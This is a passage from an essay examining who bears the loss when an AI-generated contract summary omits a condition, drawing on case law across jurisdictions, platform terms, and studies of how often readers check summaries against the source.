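But a lawyer usually knows who the summary is for. If the customer asked how to leave, a lawyer would ask whether she owed the provider anything, and would mention the condition about fees only if she did. The summary on a signing screen has to serve every customer, including those who later have a dispute.

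A chatbot could prompt the user with the same question, but models do not yet reliably detect when it is needed. One test in *Thomson* measures whether models detect when a legal question lacks necessary facts, such as which country's law applies. GPT-5.4 scored 51.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 57.0.

Lawyers make more varied mistakes than a widely used model, which can mislead all its users at once, as Arbel and Becher warned. Corbo calls this an "algorithmic monoculture" and points out that it can do harm even if the shared system is more accurate than the alternatives. Lawyers can also be liable for careless advice, while companies that supply generated summaries mostly disclaim responsibility.

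The comparison with lawyers also suggests that a short paraphrase can work when the writer knows the client's situation and can leave out every condition that does not apply to it. If the customer gave a chatbot the whole contract and told it in October that she wanted to leave and was disputing an invoice, it would have only one set of facts to deal with. It could answer, "Pay the invoice now, then make sure they have your letter by the end of October," and those 16 words would leave out nothing that matters in her case.

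## Who bears the loss when the summary and the contract differ

Suppose the customer relies on the summary's statement "You can cancel with 60 days' notice." Her letter reaches the provider on 1 October, while she is disputing a $400 invoice. In December the provider tells her that the notice had no effect because she owed fees, and that she must pay $6,000 for another year. Whether she can shift that loss to someone else depends mainly on who supplied the summary.

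### A summary from the customer's own chatbot

If a customer pasted the contract into a chatbot herself, the service provider can almost certainly hold her to the renewal clause, even if the summary differed from it. The leading English case is *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). L'Estrange, a café owner, signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading it. The machine jammed and mechanics could not fix it, but the small print excluded any warranty that the form did not state. The court held that her signature bound her to the small print even though she had not read it. Parliament has since restricted such exclusion clauses, but English courts still apply the rule about signatures, especially between businesses.

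The rule has exceptions for fraud and misrepresentation, but these generally protect a signer whom the other party misled. The provider did not write the chatbot's summary and has probably never seen it. Another exception, *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"), covers people who sign something fundamentally different from what they thought they were signing, but courts rarely apply it. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow whose glasses were broken signed a deed that she believed gave her house to her nephew. The deed transferred the house to his business associate, and the House of Lords refused to treat it as void. The exception would not help a customer who misunderstood one condition in a software contract.

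She would have a stronger case if the provider knew about her mistake before she signed. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per skin. The court would not let the buyer enforce the offer, because he must have realised it was an error. The same principle could help a customer who had emailed her chatbot's summary to the provider and asked if it was right. If the provider said yes, it would have made the misstatement itself. If it ignored the email and took her signature, a court might refuse to hold her to a condition she had plainly misunderstood. Sending that email is probably the best protection for someone who relies on her own chatbot.

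Canadian courts give somewhat more protection to people who sign without reading. In *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning* (1978), a man hired a car, paid extra for damage cover and signed the form without reading it. The cover did not apply if the driver had drunk any alcohol. He had been drinking, and he hit a pole. The Ontario Court of Appeal ruled that he was still covered. It held that if a company ought to know that a customer is unaware of a harsh term, it cannot enforce the term unless it took reasonable steps to point it out.

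The ban on giving notice during a dispute over an invoice might be a term of that kind. But the court in *Tilden* stressed that car hire is meant to be quick, so a business that had a week to consider a software contract would get less sympathy. The High Court of Australia declined to follow the Canadian approach in 2004. Where *Tilden* applies, drafters have a reason to supply an accurate summary, because a line about unpaid fees at the top of the screen would be good evidence that the provider had pointed them out.

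The customer might try to recover the $6,000 from the company behind the chatbot instead. A 2025 ruling from Georgia, *Walters v OpenAI*, suggests how that company would defend itself. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued for defamation and lost, partly because ChatGPT had shown the journalist warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the accusation. A customer who believed a summary and lost money would have a different kind of claim, but the chatbot's maker would point to similar warnings.

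Adobe (2026) warns users of its Acrobat assistant, which can summarise contracts, that its output may be inaccurate or misleading and is not legal advice. In separate disclosures, Adobe tells users not to seek legal advice from the assistant without doing their own research or consulting someone. It adds that a citation may occasionally lead to "an unrelated section" and that users should double-check every response. A customer who followed these instructions would have to read the contract herself, so the summary would not save her that work.

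### A summary from the provider

The customer's position is much stronger if the provider put the seven-word summary on its own order page. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a woman took a wedding dress to a cleaner's and asked why she had to sign a receipt. The assistant said the shop would not accept liability for damage to the beads and sequins, but the receipt excluded liability for any damage at all. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal held that the company could not rely on the clause because its assistant had misdescribed it.

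The assistant in *Curtis* had not meant to deceive anyone, and what she said about the beads was true but incomplete. The summary "You can cancel with 60 days' notice" misleads in much the same way, because it gives only one condition, which leads the customer to assume there are no others. A court that followed *Curtis* could stop the provider from relying on the sentence about fees. The customer's October notice would then be valid, and she could keep disputing the $400.

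One serious obstacle is that she had the correct wording in front of her when she signed. In *Peekay v ANZ* (2006), a bank employee gave an experienced investor an inaccurate description of a product tied to Russian bonds. The bank then sent him documents with the true terms, which he glanced at and signed. Russia defaulted and he lost nearly all of his investment. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because he had been misled by his own assumption that the documents matched the description.

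An older case favours the customer. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor overstated the income of his practice to a buyer and offered him papers that would have revealed the truth. The buyer did not study them, and the court still let him out of the deal. The two cases are hard to reconcile fully, and an English judge would probably look closely at how easy the truth was to find. It was not very easy to find in the invented contract, where even a customer who read the renewal clause might think that a disputed charge was not outstanding, because the definition of "Fees" is several pages away. A company that offers a summary to spare customers the full text would also struggle to argue that they should have read it.

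#### When a company's chatbot gets its own policy wrong

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, read in the chatbot's reply that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

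Moffatt won on the basis of negligent misrepresentation. This required proof of five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it had made the statement negligently
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- the reliance had caused a loss

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a "remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

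The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with the correct policy. Rivers held that the link did not help Air Canada, because the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A link to the clause may therefore not protect a company from a false summary. But Moffatt's link led to a web page, while a customer at a signing screen has the contract itself open and is about to agree to it, so a judge could more easily expect her to check it.

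The damages were $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Under the same approach, the customer would have to show what she would have done if the summary had been accurate. If she would have paid the $400 and then given valid notice, her loss is the $6,000, minus any value she gets from the software in the second year. If she would have ignored the condition anyway, the summary caused her no loss.

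*Moffatt* does not bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described the case as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It said that its tariff, which is its contract with passengers, excluded liability, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the terms. Replying to Hedley, Low (2024) wondered whether the missing terms included an entire-agreement clause, and whether such a clause would have been enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

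#### Entire-agreement clauses and disclaimers

An ordinary entire-agreement clause would not defeat the claim in England. It prevents outside statements from becoming terms of the contract, but the customer complains that the summary misled her into accepting the terms. In *Axa Sun Life v Campbell Martin* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a clause replacing all earlier "representations" was not clear enough to exclude liability for misrepresentation.

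Drafters therefore often add that the customer has not relied on any outside statement. English courts can strike out such a clause if it is unreasonable, as they did in *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), where a landlord had given a tenant false information about asbestos. American courts vary more. In New York, a general entire-agreement clause does not usually block a claim for fraud, but a specific promise not to rely on statements about the matter in dispute may.

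A label on the summary itself, such as "for convenience only; the contract prevails", would help the provider more because it would make relying on the summary look less reasonable, particularly for a business. But the label would not correct errors in the summary, so a customer could accept that the contract prevails and still believe that it allows her to leave with 60 days' notice.

#### The CIGNA pension case

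Under American pension law, a company may have to pay for a misleading summary even if the summary is not part of the contract. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains that in 1998 the insurer CIGNA replaced its pension plan, which paid retirees an annuity based on salary and length of service, with one that paid a lump sum built up from annual contributions and interest. CIGNA told employees that the change would improve their benefits, but many were worse off. The federal law ERISA requires employers to give employees a plain summary of their plan, and CIGNA's summaries did not make the disadvantages clear.

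The employees sued, and the Supreme Court decided *CIGNA v Amara* in 2011. ERISA allows employees to claim benefits due under the terms of their plan. Before the ruling, courts in most parts of the country had let employees claim benefits based on the summary when it conflicted with the plan, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011). The Supreme Court majority disagreed, holding that the summaries' statements "do not themselves constitute the terms of the plan", as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *CIGNA Wins Big in Supreme Court* (2011).

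Davis Wright Tremaine's *Retirement Plans* (2011) reports that the Court ruled as it did partly out of concern that treating summaries as plan terms would sacrifice the simplicity ERISA requires of them. That concern also counts against making generated summaries binding.

The Court then pointed to another part of ERISA, which allows "appropriate equitable" relief, and mentioned three possible remedies. A court could rewrite the plan to correct the effect of the misleading information (reformation), hold the company to what it had said (estoppel), or order it to pay for the harm it had caused (surcharge). Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result but thought the Court had no need to discuss these remedies, and lawyers at first doubted how much the discussion would influence later cases. But the trial court rewrote CIGNA's plan in its employees' favour in 2012, and an appeals court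 upheld the decision in 2014.

ERISA would not apply to a software contract, but other courts could easily separate the two questions in the same way. They could hold that the summary is not the contract and that the provider must still pay for misleading the customer. The customer would then need evidence of what she had seen. If the provider generated a new summary for every visitor, a screenshot could decide the case, as Moffatt's nearly did.

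### A summary from the signing platform

On The Verge's podcast Decoder, Nilay Patel asked Docusign's chief executive, Allan Thygesen, whether a customer could sue the company after signing a contract whose clause its AI had misinterpreted. Thygesen did not say yes or no, but said Docusign needed "a ton of guardrails" against people who might say they had relied on the AI or that it was acting as their lawyer. Patel said people who paste a contract into ChatGPT have mostly themselves to blame, but a summary beside the signature box is different. Thygesen conceded that "people are going to claim things" and said Docusign had taken the necessary precautions.

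Docusign's contracts contain several of these precautions, but most of them concern the sender. The terms for its AI features require the "Customer", the business that pays for the service, to check the output, including through human review. As between Docusign and the Customer, the Customer also owns the output. The terms also apply to the service's users, who probably include signers, but Docusign addresses the duty to check and the statement about legal advice only to the Customer.

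The website terms that Docusign (2025) publishes in Australia go further. They are written to bind anyone who uses the service, and they limit Docusign's total liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months. A signer pays nothing, so her limit would be $100, a sixtieth of the customer's loss. The terms also require private arbitration for most disputes and rule out class actions, unless separate terms for a particular country differ.

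Some of this probably would not hold against a consumer. The same terms state that they do not apply to personal, consumer use, and that some of the exclusions may not be valid against consumers. A small business would find the limit harder to escape, although it could still argue that it did not agree to Docusign's terms by clicking through to sign someone else's contract.

#### Whether the sender answers for the platform's summary

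In June 2025 a sender replying to leah.breen's *Docusign Iris* (2025), a post on Docusign's forum, objected that signers often declare that they have read the document, yet Docusign was offering to summarise it "in lieu of reading it". The sender did not want anyone to have the excuse that "I gave them a legal summary option using AI". A moderator replied that the summary did not replace reading, and that senders could turn it off and would be able to review it before signers saw it.

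Reviewing the summary may not reassure a sender, because it makes the summary look more like the sender's own statement. Not reviewing it carries a different risk. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, an English company whose false statement led someone into a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A sender that had not reviewed the summary could only say that it trusted the software, and Docusign's terms warn senders that the output may be wrong.

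The sender could reply that the statement came from Docusign, and a court would first have to decide whether it did. The court would probably consider whose name was on the summary and who had turned the feature on. In the bdwilliams forum thread about switching off summaries, a moderator explained that only an account administrator can change the setting, so the employee who sent the contract may have had no say in it.

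Docusign's website terms could also put the loss back on the sender. They require users to cover Docusign's costs from third-party claims connected with their use of the service or with the documents they upload. If the signer sued Docusign and won, Docusign could try to recover the money from the business that sent her the contract. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, but a small firm on a standard plan might get a bill it did not expect.

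#### Negligence

The signer could claim that the platform itself was careless. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), English law has allowed claims for careless statements that cause purely financial loss. In that case, an advertising agency relied on a bank's reference for a client that later failed. The House of Lords recognised that a duty of care could exist, but the agency lost because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". Docusign's disclaimers are intended to protect it in the same way.

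*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989) is a closer match, and the disclaimer failed there. A mortgage lender hired surveyors to value a modest house. They missed an unsupported chimney and reported that the house needed no essential repairs. The buyer relied on their report, and the chimney later fell through the ceiling. The House of Lords held that the surveyors owed the buyer a duty even though the lender had hired them, and that it was unreasonable for them to disclaim that duty. The surveyors knew she would probably rely on the report, few buyers at that price could afford a second survey, and surveyors can insure against mistakes.

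Signing platforms are in a similar position. The sender hires the platform, the platform expects the signer to use the summary, and most signers will not pay a lawyer for a second opinion. The signer's barrister could quote Thygesen's "They just sign". But the buyer in *Smith* could hardly have inspected the chimney herself, whereas a signer can read the contract for free. The buyer had also paid the lender a fee towards the valuation, and the judges were thinking of ordinary home buyers, not businesses. A consumer signing a lease would therefore have a better claim than the customer in the example.

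American courts apply a similar rule to businesses that carelessly supply information to guide other people's transactions. Many of these courts restrict claims for purely financial loss, and they are often more willing than English courts to enforce a disclaimer.

#### Misleading conduct and consumer law

Consumer law can help a signer who has no contract with the platform. European rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit misleading statements and omissions that affect consumers' decisions, and a trader cannot remove these protections with a disclaimer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and most states also let consumers sue. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a real lawyer.

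Docusign is more careful and tells signers to see a lawyer about anything sensitive, but it also promises that they can "sign with clarity and confidence". A regulator would look at the overall impression, and small print does not usually correct the impression left by a misleading headline.

Australia, where Docusign launched the feature in January 2026, may have the most favourable law for the customer in the example. Its ban on misleading conduct in trade protects businesses as well as consumers, and a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A disclaimer helps only if it removes the false impression. In *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty* (2004), an estate agent escaped liability for a brochure with an inaccurate survey plan because the agent was plainly only passing on someone else's information. A platform would find it hard to use that defence, because its own software wrote the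 sentence about 60 days' notice.

The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a financial loss such as an unwanted renewal.

#### Unlicensed legal practice

In most American states, only a licensed lawyer may advise someone on how the law applies to their situation. Courts have applied such rules to software. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that a website that chose legal options for people filing for bankruptcy was practising law. A plain summary of a contract probably does not count as practising law. Answering "What happens if I need to cancel?" for a particular signer is more likely to count, and a "not legal advice" label does not decide the question, because courts look at what the service does.

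Texas is an exception. After a judge banned a program for writing wills and contracts, the legislature changed the law in 1999 to allow such products if they state clearly that they do not replace a lawyer's advice. A disclaimer can therefore be a complete defence there. In England the issue hardly arises, since anyone may explain a contract.

Even a successful complaint might not get the customer her $6,000. Regulators bring many of these cases, and the usual remedies are an order to stop and sometimes a refund of fees, which wouldn't help a signer who had paid none.

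### Civil-law countries

French and German courts rely less on the signed words than English courts do. Under the French Civil Code, judges must look for the parties' common intention instead of stopping at the literal meaning, and neither country has an English-style parol evidence rule. German courts presume that a signed document is complete, but a party can rebut this with evidence such as a summary from the other side.

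German law also excludes standard terms so unusual that the other party could not have expected them, even when that party is a business. A drafter's earlier statements can make a term surprising. If the provider's summary mentioned only 60 days' notice, the customer could argue that the ban on giving notice while fees were outstanding never became part of her contract. She could not argue this if the summary came from her own chatbot, because the provider would have done nothing to create her expectation.

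In France, a party that knows something decisive for the other's consent must disclose it if the other is justifiably unaware of it or trusts that party to mention it. The contract cannot exclude this duty, even with an entire-agreement clause. The provider would no doubt reply that it had disclosed the condition by printing it in the contract.

The platform may also be liable under the German Civil Code, which can hold an outsider to a contract liable if it claims a special degree of trust and so substantially influences the deal. Courts apply this rule narrowly, mostly to experts and to agents with an interest of their own. A German signer's lawyer would probably start with Thygesen's statement to Patel that Docusign wants to be "the place that people trust the most" for receiving and signing agreements.

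## Whether readers check summaries against the source

Adobe tells people who use its assistant on contracts to double-check every response, and a judge may ask why a customer did not read the clause in front of her. Both assume that people who have a summary and its source will compare them. Signing platforms' records of how often signers open the clause behind a summary would test this most directly, but no platform seems to have published any. The next best evidence comes from legal advice, health summaries and web searches, and in most of it people seldom check.

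### Legal advice and house purchases

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked British adults how willing they would be to act on legal advice from ChatGPT. The researchers prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a Reddit forum, and had both GPT-4o and UK lawyers answer them. In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from the model and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

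Half of these people saw who had written each answer and rated the two sources about equally (7.42 for the model, 7.30 for the lawyers). The other half saw no labels and rated the model's answers higher (7.23 to 6.74). A second experiment, with 78 new people and no labels, gave a similar result. In a third, 110 people did better than chance at telling the model's answers from the lawyers'. People may suspect that a model wrote something and still be ready to act on it.

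In one question, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence. The model's answer was to comply and consult a professional. The lawyer explained that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which cover height but not material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The model's answer contained no hint of this, so the homeowner would have had no particular reason to look it up.

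The model's lead was small, and the study measured what people said they would do, with no money at stake and no source to check. For contracts, the high ratings for both kinds of advice matter more than that lead, because a signer who feels that sure of a summary has little reason to open the clause. In an earlier survey led by Tina Seabrooke, one of the team, 45% said they would be likely to ask a language model for legal advice, and 58% said so for tenancy law.

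Reports from people who handle house purchases concern real contracts, but they are anecdotes, and several come from people with something to sell. Richard Bootle, co-founder of the Australian company BuySecure, warned that buyers were getting a false sense of security from ChatGPT summaries that "look helpful but often miss the details that matter" (Williams, 2026, *AI tools give buyers false confidence while overlooking red flags*). He recommended specialised review platforms, and BuySecure sells one. According to Real Estate Business, BuySecure's platform also extracts a contract's key terms and presents them in a digestible format.

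*CLAIM*, in The Negotiator, reports that the head of a British conveyancing firm complained that clients were using AI to "summarise" legal documents "rather than go through them carefully". He also runs a company that sells document-checking software to lawyers. Other firms describe clients who ask more questions. *AI-generated complaints adding delays to property transactions* (Loc, 2026) reports that RG Law's clients use AI to produce long lists of questions without fully understanding them. Today's Conveyancer describes buyers who put legal reports through AI to find points they should raise.

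These buyers use the AI to check their lawyer. None of the reports describes a buyer who compared the AI's reading with the contract.

In *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, Bouzekrai (2026), who has no product to sell, describes a client at the University of Sussex's housing law clinic who arrived with nine legal grounds for her dispute. The issues were real and her case was clearly organised, but some of the advice behind it was incomplete and some was "subtly but significantly off".

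In that case, a clinic was there to find the mistakes. Conveyancers and law clinics never meet people who rely only on a chatbot, as most people who sign a software contract do.

### Health summaries

Medical summaries are further from contracts, but researchers have tested how well people understand them. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 Americans with no medical training work through six abstracts of systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies. For the first three, people read a plain-language summary written by experts. For the other three, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, then read a summary that took those questions into account.

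The 50 participants averaged 9.83 on comprehension questions with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. Twenty-seven did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. This is encouraging for customers who ask a chatbot their own questions about a contract. However, everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have raised the scores for the personalised ones, and the summaries also differed in length and style. The questions covered points that a plain summary should contain, so the test could not measure whether readers missed details that appeared only in the abstract.

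Readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including how faithful they seemed to the original. But these ratings were almost unrelated to how much readers had understood. A signer who checks the original clause only when a summary seems poor will therefore fail to check many of the summaries she has misunderstood.

Chan and colleagues also found a drawback to personalisation when they tested five models without readers. They compared the explanations each model added with extracts from medical papers. For GPT-5.2, the extracts supported 64% of these explanations in ordinary summaries, but only about 50% when the model had a profile of the reader. Some of the unsupported explanations may have been true, since the check used only five extracts. Still, a contract summary tailored to the reader's business may contain more material from outside the contract,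 which would give the reader more to check.

### Clicks and follow-up questions

In July 2025 the Pew Research Center published an analysis of ordinary web browsing by 900 American adults, who had not been asked to read anything. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits. The figure for contracts is probably higher, because someone signing a lease has much more to lose than someone looking up a film's release date. But the shoppers who bought software without opening the licence show that having money at stake is not enough to make people careful.

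Even people asked to judge accuracy often don't check the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine chatbots and judged whether the answers were accurate. On every chatbot, they hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for a chatbot with fairly inaccurate references. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, and they had no personal stake in the answers.

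People question chatbots more often in conversation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 cases from two large collections of real chats in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases. But in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

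The 28.7% figure is hard to apply to contracts. It leaves out everyone who read an answer and left, as a signer would after reading a summary and clicking "Finish". It also counts questions such as "Are you sure?", which users put to the same model that made the claim. The chat records do not show whether anyone opened a source. About 32% of the answers used language that suggested outside support, such as a mention of research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Contract summaries are easier to check in this respect because the customer already has the contract.

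Surveys also suggest that most people don't check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users said they verified AI content. In another, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they trusted a model's output without checking it. If people overstate how often they check, as they do how often they read contracts, even fewer check than these surveys suggest.

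### What citations do to trust

Citations meant to help people check an answer can also make checking seem unnecessary. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some one and some five. About half of those who saw citations got links taken at random from other people's questions.

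People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. This figure is generous, because moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking, even if the person never opened the page.

According to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the detailed results are less striking. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some noticed something was wrong. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without a citation. The danger is therefore greatest for readers who never check the citations. In a contract summary, a wrong link would be harder to notice than a random web address, because it would still lead to a clause in the right contract.

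Citations can also help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied over-reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong output when checking would have revealed the error. They gave 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

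| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues found that sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. Even with sources available, more than two-thirds of people accepted the wrong answer, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

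Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source, while 45 clicked one on every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have already been more careful, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Even people who clicked got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

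A contract would probably be harder to check. The Brazil question needs two population figures, but the customer who clicks through to the renewal clause also has to realise that "Fees" has a special meaning and look up the definition.

Laboratory studies may well overstate how much people will check a summary against the contract when they are alone, because people behave differently when someone is watching. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for a researcher, and the rate of clicking on sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

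### Why people skip the check

Checking takes time, and usually it finds nothing. Biswas and Lin draw on research that treats checking as a choice that depends on its value, its cost and the stakes. For one statement in a contract summary, checking is worth the trouble if

*p* × *m* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the statement is wrong, *m* is the chance that the error will ever matter to this customer, and *d* is the chance that she will spot it if she checks. *L* is what the error would cost her and *c* is the cost of checking.

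Suppose 1% of summaries are wrong about leaving the contract, and the error matters to one in ten of the customers who receive them because they end up disputing an invoice. Suppose a customer who checks has a 50% chance of spotting the error, and missing it when it matters costs her $6,000. Checking is then worth $3 on average. If it takes five minutes and she values her time at $30 an hour, it costs $2.50, so it is just worthwhile. If she had to search the contract for half an hour, it would cost $15 and would not be worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, and a 50% chance of spotting the error may be optimistic after Theta.

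People signing a contract have to guess how likely its summary is to contain an error, and they judge partly by how the text reads. Kim and colleagues argue that people without the time or expertise to judge an explanation will rely on surface features such as fluency. A summary can also seem so complete that the original looks redundant. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people could check a model's answers by following links or searching the web. One participant didn't check because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". A reader of a contract summary can easily think the same, because the summary doesn't show where a condition has been left out.

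Experience can mislead people too. A customer who checks 20 statements against the contract and finds no mistakes will reasonably start to relax, but a model that gets 1% of statements wrong has an 82% chance of getting 20 in a row right. She would need to check about 300 statements without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%.

Most of a reader's experience with summaries doesn't test whether they are accurate. If she signs a contract in January because the summary wrongly says "You can cancel with 60 days' notice", the error causes no trouble until she tries to cancel. If she does that in October, the summary will have seemed accurate for nine months, and she may have relied on dozens more by then.

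### How a better model could mislead more people

The more accurate a model is, the less likely each check is to find an error, so people have less reason to check. It is unclear how strongly they respond to this. Kim and colleagues kept Theta's accuracy at 50% and left the effect of varying it to future research. Swoopes and colleagues cite a study by Kahr and colleagues in which people made repeated legal decisions with AI advice, and the accuracy of the advice strongly affected how their trust developed. That fits the argument, but trust in advice is only indirect evidence of how often people check it.

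If people do respond, an improvement in the model can increase the number who lose money. Take 100,000 customers with the same costs and chances as before, and assume that they check only when it is worthwhile:

| Result | 1% of statements wrong | 0.8% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of a check | $3.00 | $2.40 | $1.50 |
| Do customers check? | Yes | No | No |
| Customers with a wrong statement | 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
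| Customers who spot the error | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers who lose $6,000 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Total losses | $300,000 | $480,000 | $300,000 |
| Total cost of checking | $250,000 | $0 | $0 |

When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, a check is no longer worth $2.50 and everyone stops checking. Thirty more customers then lose $6,000, even though the model has improved. The error rate has to fall to 0.5% before the number of customers who lose money returns to its original level.

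Real customers would not all stop checking summaries at once, because they value their time differently and face different losses. The increase would therefore be more gradual, and there might be none if the model improved faster than customers cut back on checking. But the remaining errors would be more likely to reach a customer who had stopped checking.

Errors from better models would also be harder to spot, because better models contradict themselves less, and a contradiction is one of the few clues available to a reader who does not open the source. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave population figures that showed its own answer was wrong. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones.

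A British conveyancing firm, Bird & Co, saw a similar change when it asked ChatGPT the same first-time buyers' questions in 2023 and again after the release of GPT-5. According to Legal Futures' *Test shows ChatGPT still falling short in key areas, says conveyancer*, the early answers were shallow and often gave wrong dates and figures. The later ones were fuller and better structured but still fell short in crucial ways. Anyone who caught an obvious mistake in 2023 had a reason to be careful, but by the second test the faults were harder to notice.

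Even people who keep checking summaries against the contract may miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking a clause is a different task, but someone who has found no errors in the last hundred clauses may not read the next one very closely.

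### When it is reasonable not to check

The same table also contains the best argument for skipping the check. Losses and checking together cost the customers $550,000 at an error rate of 1% and $480,000 at 0.8%. At the lower rate, more people lose money, but the group is better off because nobody spends five minutes on a check that nearly always finds nothing. People trust train timetables and bank statements for much the same reason.

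This reasoning suits contracts where a mistake costs little money. If a customer pays $8 a month for a streaming service and can cancel from a menu, a mistake in the summary will probably cost her a month's fee, so spending half an hour reading the terms would make little sense. Most terms of service that people accept are probably like this, though some also give away personal data or the right to sue, and those losses are harder to value.

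Weighing the cost of checking a summary against the average loss from not checking suits a large company better than a small one. A firm that signs thousands of software contracts a year can absorb an occasional unwanted renewal, but a café owner who signs one can't spread the loss over many contracts. If $6,000 is most of her profit for the year, she should be willing to spend more than the average loss of $2.50 to avoid a small chance of losing that much. Leases, personal guarantees and long contracts that renew automatically are worth checking for the same reason.

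She can check only the few statements likely to involve large sums. In most contracts these are the statements about what she must pay, how long she is committed, how she can leave and what she owes if something goes wrong. At five minutes each, checking four of them would take 20 minutes, compared with more than three hours for all 40.

The value of checking also depends on when she does it. When the customer signs, she does not know whether she will ever dispute an invoice, so the calculation uses only a one-in-ten chance that the error will matter. In October she is disputing one, and opening the clause before she sends her notice is worth $15, six times what it costs, even if only 0.5% of summaries get the statement wrong. She can still pay the $400 and make her notice valid, but she can no longer negotiate the condition. With some terms, such as a personal guarantee, October would be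 too late to do anything.

People probably underestimate *p* in all these calculations, because they judge a model's reliability by the mistakes they notice, which are mostly false statements. Omissions are more common in legal summaries but much harder to notice. A seven-word summary of a renewal clause has far more than a 1% chance of leaving out a condition. A customer who skipped the check because the model had never told her anything false would be overlooking the risk of omissions.

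## What clause links and side-by-side views change for readers

Clause links and side-by-side views make it easier for a customer to check a summary's claim, such as "You can cancel with 60 days' notice", against the contract, but checking helps her only if she notices what is wrong.

The two most direct experiments on how links affect readers seem to have conflicting results. In one, people reading medical notes caught far more of a model's mistakes when the summary had links. In the other, people reading terms of service much preferred linked summaries to plain text but understood the terms no better.

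### Catching a mistake in a short note

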